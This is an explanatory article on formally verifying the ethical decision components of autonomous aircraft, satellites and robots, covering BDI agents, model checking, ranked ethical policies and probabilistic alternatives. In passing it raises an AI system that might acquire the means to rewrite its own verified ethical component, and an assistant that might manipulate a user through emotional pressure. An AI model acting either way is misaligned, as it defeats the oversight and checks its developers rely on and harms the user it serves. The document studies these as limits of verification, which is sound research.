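# Formal verification of ethical decision components in autonomous systems

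## What an ethical component is and what it means to verify one

Formal verification of ethical decision components is an area of computer science that deals with machines that make some of their own ethical choices. Researchers write down the rules for those choices, put them in a separate part of the machine's software, and use a computer to prove that this part follows the rules in every case it could encounter. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, then at the University of Liverpool, did much of the founding work with their colleagues.

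In one test case from *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, an unmanned aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. A route planner then gives it three unsafe options: a field with overhead power lines, a field with people in it, and an empty public road. All three break the rule against low flying, and the road and the power-line field also put critical infrastructure at risk. The software compares the three and picks the road.

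The ethical component is the part of the software that makes this comparison. It works from written rules and priorities called the ethical policy. Some ethical components can only veto plans. For example, Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, an early design for military aircraft, checks plans before execution and blocks any that break the rules.

### Why the ethical choice gets its own component

The authorities that certify conventional aircraft take the pilot's ethics for granted. They assume that a civilian pilot does not intend to commit murder and will break the Rules of the Air if a life depends on it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, observe that a safety analysis rarely goes further than this. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to make these assumptions about, so the manufacturer needs other evidence that it will behave ethically. Engineers can,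 however, inspect software in a way they cannot inspect a pilot.

How much engineers learn from inspecting an ethical component depends on how they built it. One traditional design is the hybrid automaton, a set of operating modes with equations that govern the machine's motion within each mode. This design mixes decisions with flight control, and Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) report in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that verifying it scales poorly as the decisions get more complicated. They instead separate the decision-maker from the autopilot, which keeps the continuous work of holding a course. The decision-maker receives only simple alerts, such as whether the fuel has dropped below a threshold. This reduces a practically endless range of sensor readings to a modest number of yes-or-no facts, which an automatic checker can go through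 one combination at a time.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) similarly recommends that safety-critical systems in general use explicit rules for high-level decisions and neural networks only for tasks that suit them better, such as recognising objects in images. The drawbacks are that somebody has to write the rules and that some problems are hard to express as rules.

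A machine can behave ethically without an ethical component. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor calls a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers built ethical considerations into its design. His examples are a cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, and a device that warns a pilot when the ground is close. An explicit ethical agent has general principles of conduct, applies them to the situation at hand, and can reasonably resolve conflicts between them. In Moor's words, it acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Moor's weakest kind, the ethical impact agent, is a machine whose actions merely have ethical consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. His strongest kind, the full ethical agent, has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

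An ethical component makes a system explicitly ethical, the level below full moral agency on Moor's scale. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that explicit ethics is needed because machines work in a growing variety of places, and designers can no longer foresee the ethics of every course of action. Because such a system is not a full moral agent, the people who develop or deploy it remain responsible for its reasoning and need a way to check it.

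A top-down system applies an ethical theory that its designers have written out, while a bottom-up system learns ethical behaviour from examples. Dennis and Fisher consider top-down systems generally easier to verify, though existing techniques also work on a system that learns its rules and then stores them explicitly.

### How a BDI agent decides

The low-fuel aircraft's decision-maker is a BDI agent, a program that chooses what to do from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, all of which are stored data. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) allow the beliefs to be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. They had built an air-traffic management system of this type and were testing it at Sydney airport.

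Their argument for having beliefs, desires and intentions comes from the air-traffic problem. The system needs beliefs because no single reading gives it the whole state of the wind and the traffic, so it has to keep an updated record. It needs desires because it has several objectives, such as landing one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while making the most of the runway, and these may not all be achievable together. The need for intentions is less obvious. A program that reconsiders everything at each step spends its time calculating while the wind changes, but one that never reconsiders may carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. An intention records the course of action the program has chosen and will follow until something significant changes.

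In operation, a BDI agent repeats a cycle. For the low-fuel aircraft it goes roughly like this:

1. *Perceive.* The fuel subsystem sends an alert.
2. *Update beliefs.* The agent adds "fuel is low" to its store of beliefs and, in response, takes on the goal of landing.
3. *Choose a plan.* The agent looks for plans that serve this goal and whose conditions match its current beliefs. It selects one, which becomes an intention.
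4. *Act.* The agent carries out the next step of the plan, usually by handing an instruction to the autopilot, and goes back to perceiving.

A plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. In another of the aircraft scenarios, the trigger is the goal of avoiding a collision. The condition is that the aircraft is in its emergency-avoidance phase and has no route yet. The steps are to request a right turn from the route planner, fly it, and wait to see whether the danger passes. In a typical BDI language, a programmer writes all the plans in advance, but when the aircraft's own plans run out, it requests more from an outside planner. The ethical policy then determines which of them to try.

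### Model checking with four states

Model checking means automatically exploring every possible run of a finite system to see whether a stated property always holds. A toy version of the aircraft, with four states and a programming mistake, shows how it works.

| State | What the agent believes | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising | nothing of note | Cruising or Searching |
| Searching | fuel is low | Road or Crowd |
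| Road | fuel is low; it has landed | Road |
| Crowd | fuel is low; it has landed; people are in danger | Crowd |

A run is any path through the table that begins at Cruising. There are infinitely many runs, since the aircraft can cruise for any length of time before the alert comes. But the table has only four states and six possible steps between them, so a checker that records the states it has visited can cover every state and step quickly.

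Three operators, along with ordinary words like "not" and "if", are enough to state a property. *Always*, written $\Box$, means at every moment from now on. *Eventually*, written $\Diamond$, means at some moment from now on. *The agent believes*, written $B$, means that the statement after it is among the agent's current beliefs.

Suppose the programmer wants the agent never to believe that it has put people in danger:

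$$\Box\, \neg B\,\textit{danger}$$

The checker follows Cruising, Searching, Road and finds nothing wrong. It returns to Searching, tries the other step, reaches Crowd, and stops. It then reports the run Cruising, Searching, Crowd as a counterexample, which is a run from the start in which the property fails. The programmer can read it step by step and see that the fault is in Searching, perhaps because the program chooses the nearest site without checking who is there. Once the programmer removes the step from Searching to Crowd, the checker finds no violation in any run, which amounts to a proof that the property holds.

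Now suppose the programmer also asks for $\Diamond B\,\textit{landed}$, that the agent eventually believes it has landed. This fails even for the repaired program. The counterexample is the run in which the aircraft cruises forever and no fuel alert ever arrives. Nothing is wrong with the program here; the programmer asked for the wrong thing. What was presumably meant is

$$\Box\,(B\,\textit{fuel\_low} \rightarrow \Diamond B\,\textit{landed})$$

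or, in words, whenever the agent believes that fuel is low, it will eventually believe that it has landed. That holds. The same thing happens outside toy examples: Fisher and his co-authors found that checking an aircraft agent against the Rules of the Air can turn up inconsistencies in the rules.

Real counterexamples can be much harder to foresee. Fisher and colleagues tried to prove that a satellite knocked off its path by a leaking fuel line would always eventually return to it. The attempt failed and exposed several bugs. In one, a request to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery, the old and new goals interacted, and the satellite tried to go to two places at once. Ordinary testing would have caught this only if someone had thought to send that request at that moment.

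They used Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker that works on the agent's own code. Many model checkers work instead on an abstract model of the program, which someone has to build first, and a mistake in the model can hide a mistake in the program. AJPF runs the code inside a modified Java virtual machine and, wherever execution could go more than one way, explores each branch in turn. This is typically much slower than checking an abstract model. It happens before deployment, however, so it does not slow down the working agent, as Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) note in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*.

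### Verification and validation

Everything described so far is verification, which means showing that a system meets its stated specification. Validation means showing that the specification is the one people wanted. Luckcuck repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's version of the distinction, in which verification answers the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?"

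For the aircraft, verification can establish that the agent picks the road whenever the ethical policy favours the road. It cannot establish whether the policy should prioritise a person in a field over a power line that may supply a hospital, so a verified component may still follow a bad policy. Judging the policy is a matter for validation, which needs evidence from people. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) recounts a proposal for an "ethical Turing test", in which an ethicist and the machine respond to the same dilemmas and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. This assumes that the ethicist is right, or at least that ethicists mostly agree.

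### Beliefs and the world

The properties in the toy example are all about what the agent believes. None of them mentions where the people actually are. This is a deliberate feature of the method. A traditional safety property has the form $\Box \neg \textit{bad}$, nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with $\Box B \neg \textit{bad}$, which they gloss as the agent never believing that something bad happens. (Read strictly, their formula asks for slightly more than the toy's $\Box \neg B\,\textit{danger}$: the agent has to believe that all is well, and having no opinion is not enough.)

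Their main reason is that nobody has an exact model of the world. To prove that an aircraft will never hurt anyone, engineers would have to describe how wind, engines and bystanders behave, and the proof would depend on assumptions in that model that even the modellers might lose track of. The agent's choices, by contrast, are finite and can be inspected. The second reason is an analogy with how we judge people. We generally say a person acted safely if they considered all the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could see, even if it turned out badly.

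One example from Fisher and colleagues is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The robot may still leave behind a survivor whom its sensors cannot detect under the rubble. Fisher and colleagues do not count this as an error in the agent, because it did not "knowingly" leave anyone behind. They would count it as an error if the robot had left while believing that someone was there. The outcome is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking the agent's beliefs. The method proves that an agent chooses for the right reasons in the sense that the proof covers both the choice and the beliefs that led to it.

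The distinction is useful, but it makes some guarantees easy to satisfy. An aircraft whose camera never registers people will never believe that it has endangered any, so it satisfies the toy property even if it lands on a crowd. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this. They separate the question of whether the system makes only correct choices given its beliefs from the question of how accurate those beliefs are, and say that their article addresses only the first. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the aircraft study, includes the same limit in its main claim, which is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

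Newer work has the same limit. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a program that ranks actions by the ethical properties they violate. In one example, an assistant could use misleading emotional pressure to steer a user. The program rejects this option, provided that something upstream has labelled it as manipulative. If the label is wrong, the program can recommend manipulation even when its logic is correct.

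All of these proofs also concern a component that does not change after the checker examines it. In 2013 Fisher and colleagues wrote that they had not considered planning and learning in any detail, but many of the systems that people now want to verify do both. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents built on large language models, and finds that temporal logic (the logic of "always" and "eventually") and model checking are central to that work too. But the plans these agents produce may be open-ended, and no programmer wrote them in advance. An ethical component with a valid proof could sit inside such a system while engineers retrain the network that supplies its beliefs and the planner proposes actions that the component's policy does not cover. The system might even acquire the means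 to rewrite the component. What can anyone then conclude from the proof about the whole system as it changes?

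## Ranking ethical concerns and proving that an agent obeys the ranking

To prove that a component follows an ethical policy, someone must first write the policy in a form that a program can apply. For their 2013 study of an unmanned aircraft, Dennis and colleagues used four general concerns: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, and do not damage property. They offered the list as an illustration and assumed that the aircraft flies only in civilian settings. They ranked the concerns by how bad it is to violate them, with harm to people the worst and damage to property the least bad.

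The aircraft may violate any of these concerns, but only when it has no better option. This is the main difference from a component that can only veto. In the low-fuel case, each of the three available landings breaks at least one rule, so such a component would block them all and leave the aircraft without a plan.

### From general concerns to ranks

Dennis and colleagues call the four general concerns "formal", a term from moral philosophy for concerns stated without reference to any particular situation. A formal concern does not tell the aircraft what to avoid at a given moment. Moving ten metres to the left could injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground and is probably harmless when it is in the air. The designers therefore write concrete versions of the concerns for each phase of flight, such as lining up on the runway or landing. Each entry in the policy has the form

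$$E(c, \varphi, i)$$

where $c$ is the flight phase, $\varphi$ is the concrete concern and $i$ is its rank, a whole number from 1 upwards. A higher rank means a graver violation.

Translating the general policy into concrete ones can change the order of the concerns. In the general policy, damaging the aircraft is worse than damaging property. In the concrete policies for two of the three test cases, damage to the aircraft ranks lowest, below damage to airport hardware in one case and to power lines in the other. This may be justified, since broken runway lights or a power cut can in turn hurt people. But the prototype stores only the concrete concerns, with no link to the general ones, so it would not flag the change.

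The scheme also assumes that the designers know every phase in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. Dennis and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong when two phases overlap. One phase's policy ranks concern A below concern B, and the other's ranks A below C. Neither policy compares B with C, so the agent cannot tell whether a plan that violates B is better or worse than one that violates C.

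### How the agent compares plans

When comparing two plans, the agent prefers the one whose gravest violation has the lower rank. If those ranks are equal, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank. If the counts are equal too, it compares the counts at the next rank down.

These are the ranks for the low-fuel aircraft:

| Concern | Rank | Field with power lines | Field with people | Empty public road |
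|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not collide with people | 5 | | violated | |
| Do not damage critical infrastructure | 4 | violated | | violated |
| Do not collide with objects on the ground | 3 | violated | | |
| Do not break the 500-foot low-flying rule | 2 | violated | violated | violated |
| Do not damage own aircraft | 1 | violated | | |

The agent first rules out the field with people, because it is the only option with a violation at rank 5. The power-line field, with ranks {4, 3, 2, 1}, and the road, with {4, 2}, each have one violation at rank 4, so the agent compares them at rank 3. Only the power-line field has a violation there, so the agent chooses the road without considering the two lowest ranks. Under a rule that only counted violations, the road and the field with people would have tied at two each.

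This result depends on the concrete concerns. In a later account of the emergency landing, Dennis and Fisher use only the four general concerns and label landing on the road and landing in the power-line field both as damage to property, so the two options tie. The road is preferred only when the separate concern about objects on the ground is included.

The first clause of the formal definition printed in the 2013 paper appears to contain an error that matters to anyone implementing the rule. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sets of concerns that plans 1 and 2 violate. Under that clause, plan 1 is more ethical if some concern in $S_2$ outranks every concern in $S_2$. This can never be true, because no concern outranks itself, so the second $S_2$ should presumably be $S_1$.

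Under the second clause, which covers ties, plan 1 is better if it has fewer violations at some rank and each graver violation in $S_1$ has exactly one counterpart of the same rank in $S_2$. Suppose plan 1 violates two concerns of rank 4, and plan 2 violates one of rank 4 and one of rank 3. Plan 2 is better because it has fewer violations at rank 4. But plan 1 is also better, because it has fewer at rank 3 and each of its rank-4 violations has exactly one counterpart in plan 2. Read literally, the definition makes each plan more ethical than the other. Requiring equal counts at every graver rank would fix this.

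That seems to be the intended meaning. In the lecture slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis sets aside the concerns that both plans violate and compares the worst of those that remain. All three aircraft cases fit this reading.

### Ethan and the outside planner

Dennis and colleagues wrote their agents in Ethan, a language they made by extending the BDI language Gwendolen. Ethan's code is public under the name Ethical Gwendolen in MCAPL, the software distribution that contains AJPF. An Ethan agent's own plans count as ethical by default, on the assumption that its programmers have verified them against the Rules of the Air. The agent uses the ethical policy only when it has no suitable plan or the plans it tried have failed.

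To detect the second situation, the agent records the plans it has used for its current goal and does not use the same one twice. When it has none left, it sends an outside planner its goal and the concerns that apply in the current flight phase. The planner returns new plans, each annotated with the concerns it risks violating. The agent adds these plans to its library and uses the ranking to choose the best of them.

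The agent sends the planner the concerns but not their ranks. Dennis and colleagues decided against sending the whole policy and having the planner return only the best plan, because an operator might not want to reveal its policy to the planner. Their design also keeps the ethical comparison inside the agent, where the model checker can examine it. The annotations still come from the planner. In the prototype, this was a stand-in that returned a fixed list of routes for each scenario, so the study did not test whether a real planner would label its plans correctly.

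The case of the erratic intruder shows why the agent needs to remember what it has tried. The aircraft is cruising when another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. All of the agent's own plans obey the rules and would make it turn right again. Since it has already used that plan, it asks the planner, which offers three more:

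- Turn left, which breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2).
- Make an emergency landing, which breaks the 500-foot rule (2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (3) and other aircraft (4).
- Return to base, which risks hitting other aircraft (4).

In the scenario, the agent turns left, but the intruder matches this turn as well, so the agent follows the next best plan, which is to return to base. This plan is better than the emergency landing because both have a violation at rank 4 and the landing has another at rank 3.

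In the third case, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off while a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. The agent can turn left, damaging its own aircraft and some runway lights. It can turn right, damaging its own aircraft and possibly hitting an airport worker who has strayed into the area. Or it can continue straight and risk hitting the manned aircraft. The ranks, from least to most grave, are own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2), people (3) and manned aircraft (4), so the agent turns left.

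### Four properties of the intruder case

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check the intruder case. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that each of the planner's three plans could succeed or fail and the checker had to cover every order in which the agent might try them. They proved four properties, one for each concern. At every moment in every run:

1. If the agent's chosen plan breaks the right-turn rule, every other untried plan violates at least one of the four concerns.
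2. If it breaks the 500-foot rule, every other untried plan breaks that rule too or risks hitting an object or an aircraft.
3. If it risks hitting an object on the ground, every other untried plan risks hitting an object or an aircraft.
4. If it risks hitting an aircraft, so does every other untried plan.

Each check explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on an iMac with 4 GB of memory.

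Together, the properties establish that the agent violates a concern only when every remaining alternative violates something at least as grave. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't ensure that the agent always picks the least bad plan. For example, after turning left fails, a faulty agent might make the emergency landing when it could have returned to base. Both plans risk hitting an aircraft, but the landing also involves two further violations, so the ranking favors returning to base. The faulty agent would still pass all four checks, because the risk of hitting an aircraft while returning to base is enough to satisfy each property that applies.

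The four properties therefore do not test how the agent breaks ties, and in the low-fuel case a tie-break put the road ahead of the power lines. Dennis and colleagues write that further similar properties can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option. They make this stronger claim in the 2016 journal version.

Dennis and colleagues describe their 2013 verification work as preliminary. AJPF's language for stating properties could refer to beliefs but not to ethical concerns, so they had the agent store extra beliefs about which plans were available, which it had tried, and which concerns the chosen plan violated. They considered this undesirable because beliefs can affect what an agent does, and these existed only for the checker. Extending the property language would have been better, but they left that for later. They also left open how well the method scales beyond a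 very small system of 54 states.

### A ranking entered backwards

The 2013 paper gives two different rankings for the brake-failure case. The prose uses the ranking above, in which hitting a manned aircraft is the gravest outcome. The printed code reverses the numbers for the same four concerns: own aircraft 4, airport hardware 3, people 2, manned aircraft 1. This is most likely a slip in an abridged listing rather than a different convention, because the code for the intruder case gives graver concerns higher numbers, as the prose does. Dennis's slides show the aircraft turning left, as the prose ranking requires.

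If an agent ran with the printed ranks, it would instead continue straight on towards the manned aircraft, because that option would score only {1}, while turning left would score {4, 3} and turning right {4, 2}.

Whether a proof would catch a reversed ranking depends on where the property gets its ranks. If the property is that the agent always chooses the plan its stored policy rates as least bad, the reversed agent satisfies it, because it obeys its policy in every run. The checker would report no violation however many states it explored.

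The properties for the intruder case, by contrast, list the concerns by name. Someone who wrote similar properties for the brake failure, working from the ranking in the prose, would require that the agent risk hitting the manned aircraft only if every other plan also risks this. The reversed agent violates this requirement, and the checker would produce the violating run as a counterexample. The properties are therefore worth writing separately from the policy, even though this means writing the same ranking twice. The benefit disappears if the engineer copies the order from the policy file into the properties. If the people who chose the ranking were wrong about what matters most, both versions will contain the same mistake.

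### Probability and degree of harm

Critics often object that a strict ranking ignores how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Dennis and colleagues state that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not how severely. The planner's annotations do not include probabilities either.

In the low-fuel case, the field with people gets the same label whether it contains one walker in a far corner or a festival crowd. The agent chooses the road even if the chance of hitting the walker is one in ten thousand and landing on the road is certain to cut off a town's electricity. Adding more violations at rank 4 would make no difference, because the comparison ends at rank 5.

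A designer can recover some of the missing detail by splitting a concern by likelihood, for example by ranking "will probably hit people" high and "might possibly hit people" much lower. The comparison rule and the method of checking it stay the same. But someone has to choose the cut-off between "probably" and "possibly", and several smaller harms together still cannot outweigh a larger one.

The standard way to take account of both likelihood and degree is to maximise expected utility. The program gives every outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results for each action. The numbers are hard to choose. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, then ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people would accept. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical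 Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, also doubt that a function can easily capture human well-being, and add that the usual techniques for optimising several goals at once make a system harder to inspect and verify. A strict ranking avoids both the choice of numbers and the added difficulty of verification, which counts in its favour. But Dennis and Fisher list how far to annotate plans with severity and uncertainty as an open problem.

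Dennis has since worked on a reply to the objection with Simon Kolker and others. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), they note that the aircraft framework does not address how likely the outcomes are. They also reject the simplest way of adding probability to strict rules, which is to forbid any action that might break one, because almost any action might and the restriction would be far too severe. Another option is to forbid an action only when the chance of breaking a rule exceeds a threshold, but it is then tempting to let the threshold depend on how much good the action might do, which starts to turn the rule into a utility calculation.

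An alternative comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each action, the program lists the possible outcomes and evaluates the decision in hindsight from each one. An outcome counts against the action only if, by the same ethical principle, another action could have turned out better and also had better prospects when the choice was made. A sensible decision that turns out badly through bad luck is therefore not a mistake. The program picks the action most likely to lead to an outcome that doesn't count against it.

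The test case is a university library system that can recommend a useful book to a student on the night before a test. The system can identify the book only by looking at what other students borrowed. The student has a 54% chance of passing with the recommendation and a 30% chance without it, but recommending the book also carries a 5% chance that the other students find out their records were used. If a pass is worth 1 and discovery is worth −1, recommending the book has an expected value of 0.49, compared with 0.30 for withholding it, so the system recommends it. If discovery is worth −5, the expected value of recommending falls to 0.29, so the system withholds the book. The decision changes at −4.8, and it is hard to justify choosing −4.7 over −4.9.

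Kolker and colleagues recognise that such numbers are subjective, so they sort the values into classes, where anything in a higher class outweighs everything in a lower one. If discovery goes in the higher class and passing in the lower, the program withholds the book. But this strict ranking has the same drawback as before, because a 5% chance of discovery now outweighs any improvement in the student's chance of passing.

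The 2025 paper extends the method from single actions to sequences. Kolker and colleagues note that earlier methods for ranking plans by ethical principles, including the aircraft study, assume that the outcome of each action is certain. They test their method on a dilemma from the ethics literature in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. In their version, a new supply arrives in 200 minutes. For every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla a 10% chance.

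When the two lives have equal priority, the program has Hal steal the insulin. This matches most people's intuition, since he is in much greater danger. The program also classifies the choice as a dilemma, because Hal may take the insulin and die anyway. Adding a rule against stealing, with the same priority, does not change the decision but makes more of the possible outcomes hard to defend.

When Carla's life strictly outranks Hal's, the result changes and Hal must stay at home, because no risk to Carla is acceptable. By the paper's figures, his chance of surviving twenty ten-minute periods without insulin is about one in ninety million. If Hal's life outranks Carla's, any chance of saving him justifies putting her at risk. Few people would endorse either policy, and both follow from ranking one concern strictly above another. The equal-priority result seems far more reasonable to me, but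 it depends on numbers that a strict ranking does not need.

These methods also make the component harder to check. The program solved the small insulin problem in under a tenth of a second, but Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and they recommend the current algorithm only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. A model checker can go through every combination of the yes-or-no labels that a ranked policy takes as input, but it can't go through every probability, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The 2023 program also accepts verbal estimates, such as "probable" for anything within 12 percentage points of 75%. A fixed vocabulary like this would give a checker a finite set of inputs again, but it would also treat a 64% risk and an 86% risk as the same.

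## Checking an ethical component against every input it could receive

The check of the aircraft's response to the erratic intruder used three plans with fixed labels. In service, a planner could return plans with any mix of labels, so a more general check gives the ethical component every possible mix and tests whether it chooses correctly each time. Researchers have done this for two robots, the second of which was developed from the first.

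Both studies follow a procedure that Dennis and colleagues set out in their work on separating decision-makers from autopilots:

1. *Isolate the component.* Engineers detach the decision-making program from the sensors, motors and simulators around it.
2. *List its inputs.* They read through the code and note every fact that can reach the program from outside.
3. *Build a verification environment.* This is a stand-in for the outside world. Whenever the component asks for information, the environment returns a random selection from the list. The model checker treats each random choice as a fork and follows every branch.
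4. *State the properties.* These mention only the component's inputs, beliefs and choices.
5. *Run the checker.*
6. *Read the counterexamples.* The fault may lie in the component or the property, but a counterexample may also rest on a combination of inputs that could never occur.

The robot that searches for earthquake survivors has one input to check, which is whether its sensors detect a human. A satellite agent needed a longer list, including which thrusters were broken and which position the satellite was near. One of its inputs was the name of a plan that another program generated. The name could have been almost anything, but the agent passed it along without examining it, so a single placeholder could stand for every possible name.

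If a property passes the check, it holds for every combination of inputs on the list, however the outside world behaves. Dennis and colleagues simplified the timing by having their environment change the inputs only when the agent acts, as if reasoning took no time.

Checking the satellite also took much longer with extra inputs. With thrusters that never failed, the check covered 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of the three thrusters could fail, a similar check covered 16,609 states and took an hour and 19 minutes.

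### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small wheeled robot that simulates its possible actions before it chooses one. Its consequence engine runs these simulations to predict how each action would turn out for the robot and any human nearby, and scores the danger to each of them. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into a hole.

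In their example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe; human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide; neither falls |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe; human falls |

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the engine in a form that AJPF can check. Their version goes through the actors in a fixed order of priority. For the first actor, it adds up the scores of each action's outcomes and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then does the same for the next actor with the remaining actions.

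With humans first, the totals are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so only "ahead right" remains and the robot bumps into the human. With the robot first, "ahead left" and "stand still" both remain because they score 0. The human falls in either case, so the second filter keeps both actions. The robot then takes whichever one brings it closer to its goal.

Adding the two columns would also favour "ahead right", with a total of 8. The two methods differ if the collision would send the robot into the hole, which changes the scores to 10 for the robot and 4 for the human. The sum is then 14, so adding favours standing still, which totals 10. The filter still picks the collision because it compares the scores for the human first.

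Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this strict priority has a drawback because it prevents the robot from coming slightly too close to a human to escape its own destruction. Within a group of actors, however, the engine adds scores together. If it treats all humans as one group, it ranks three low-speed collisions (12) as worse than one human falling into the hole (10), and few people would agree with that ranking.

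### A correct engine and a human who usually falls

Winfield and colleagues tested their original engine on small mobile robots called e-pucks. One robot ran the engine and others stood in for humans. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Every half-second, the engine simulated about 30 possible destinations, looking ten seconds ahead, and scored each with a weighted sum instead of the simple table above.

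With one "human" to protect, the robot succeeded in every run. With two, it saved only one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to a blog post by Winfield (2014) with the same title as the paper. In those 14 runs the robot had time to save one of them, but it "dithered". In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) explains that the engine could change the robot's decision every half-second, so the robot would start towards one human, turn towards the other, and reach neither in time.

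To check their rewritten engine, Dennis and colleagues needed a world with finitely many states, so they used a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that no human ever falls, because in some runs the hole lies between the robot and a human. Dennis and colleagues instead proved the weaker property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen. They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. PRISM calculated that the first human never falls and the second falls with probability 0.71875.

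That figure results from a decision that the engine left to another part of the program. At the start, neither human has moved, so nothing indicates that either is in danger. Every move that avoids the hole is equally safe, and the engine permits them all. A separate rule then picks the safe square closest to the robot's goal, which is in the far corner. When the second human approaches the hole, the robot is on the wrong side of it and would fall in before reaching them. The engine can only choose among the available actions, and by then none of them would save the second human.

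The engine evaluates one action at a time, so it cannot detect that a safe move now will leave only bad moves later. An engine that could might have kept the robot out of that position. Dennis and colleagues list this as a limitation. The limitation lies in the design, which the engine implements correctly.

The grid also gives little indication of how often the physical robot would succeed. On the grid, the robot can cross any distance in one step and the humans move at random intervals, whereas in the arena the robot needed time to travel and the "humans" moved steadily.

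Dennis and colleagues therefore also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, and the verification environment assigned each one any combination of four predicted outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, and robot in a collision. This allows 16 combinations for each action, or 65,536 for all four. They proved that the engine keeps to its priorities whatever the simulator predicts. It selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if the other three are predicted to do the same. It selects an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same or harm a human.

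### A robot that follows Asimov's laws

The 2015 study checked a rewritten engine, so its proofs did not cover the Python program that had controlled the e-pucks. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried to address this. They wrote an ethical component in Python with BDIPython, their own library for BDI agents, and translated it automatically into a model for AJPF. Automatic translation makes rewriting mistakes less likely, but AJPF still checks a translation rather than the code on the robot.

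Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from science fiction, as their ethical policy. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law. The third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. Bremner and colleagues do not recommend these laws for real robots, but chose them because they are simple and well known.

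The robot's ordinary controller proposes tasks, such as walking to a certain object. Before the robot acts, a simulator predicts where each task would take the robot and the human. The ethical component compares these predictions. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, it calls a planner, which suggests three points where the robot could step into the human's path. The simulator evaluates these too, and the component picks the best task from both sets. A recorder logs each step so that people can later reconstruct the decision. The planner lets the component start a rescue that the controller never proposed, which a component that can only veto tasks cannot do.

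The component compares tasks on one measure at a time and goes on to the next only if there is a tie:

- how far the human stays from danger;
- how close the robot gets to its objective, when a human has ordered it there;
- how far the robot stays from danger.

Two tasks also tie if both are good enough, such as when both keep the human at least 1.5 metres from danger. Changing these thresholds changes the robot's ethics. For example, a higher threshold for its own safety makes it more protective of itself.

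Two rules settle any remaining ties. If the human is far from danger, the component selects the task that gives the robot the longest wait at the meeting point, in case the simulator's timing is wrong. If the human is close to danger, it selects the one with the shortest walk, because the robot might fall over on the way.

An earlier version of the robot combined all its measures into one number. Bremner and colleagues dropped the combined number partly to keep the set of inputs finite. Comparing two tasks on one of the three main measures has only three possible results: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie.

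The demonstration used two humanoid NAO robots, one of which played the human, in an arena with one dangerous object and one safe object.

| Demonstration | Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The "human" stands still, and the robot's own objective is the dangerous object | Walked to the safe object instead |
| Obedience | The same, but the "human" has ordered the robot to go there | Walked to the dangerous object |
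| Rescue | The "human" walks towards danger, and the robot's objective is the safe object | Intercepted the "human", then went to the safe object |
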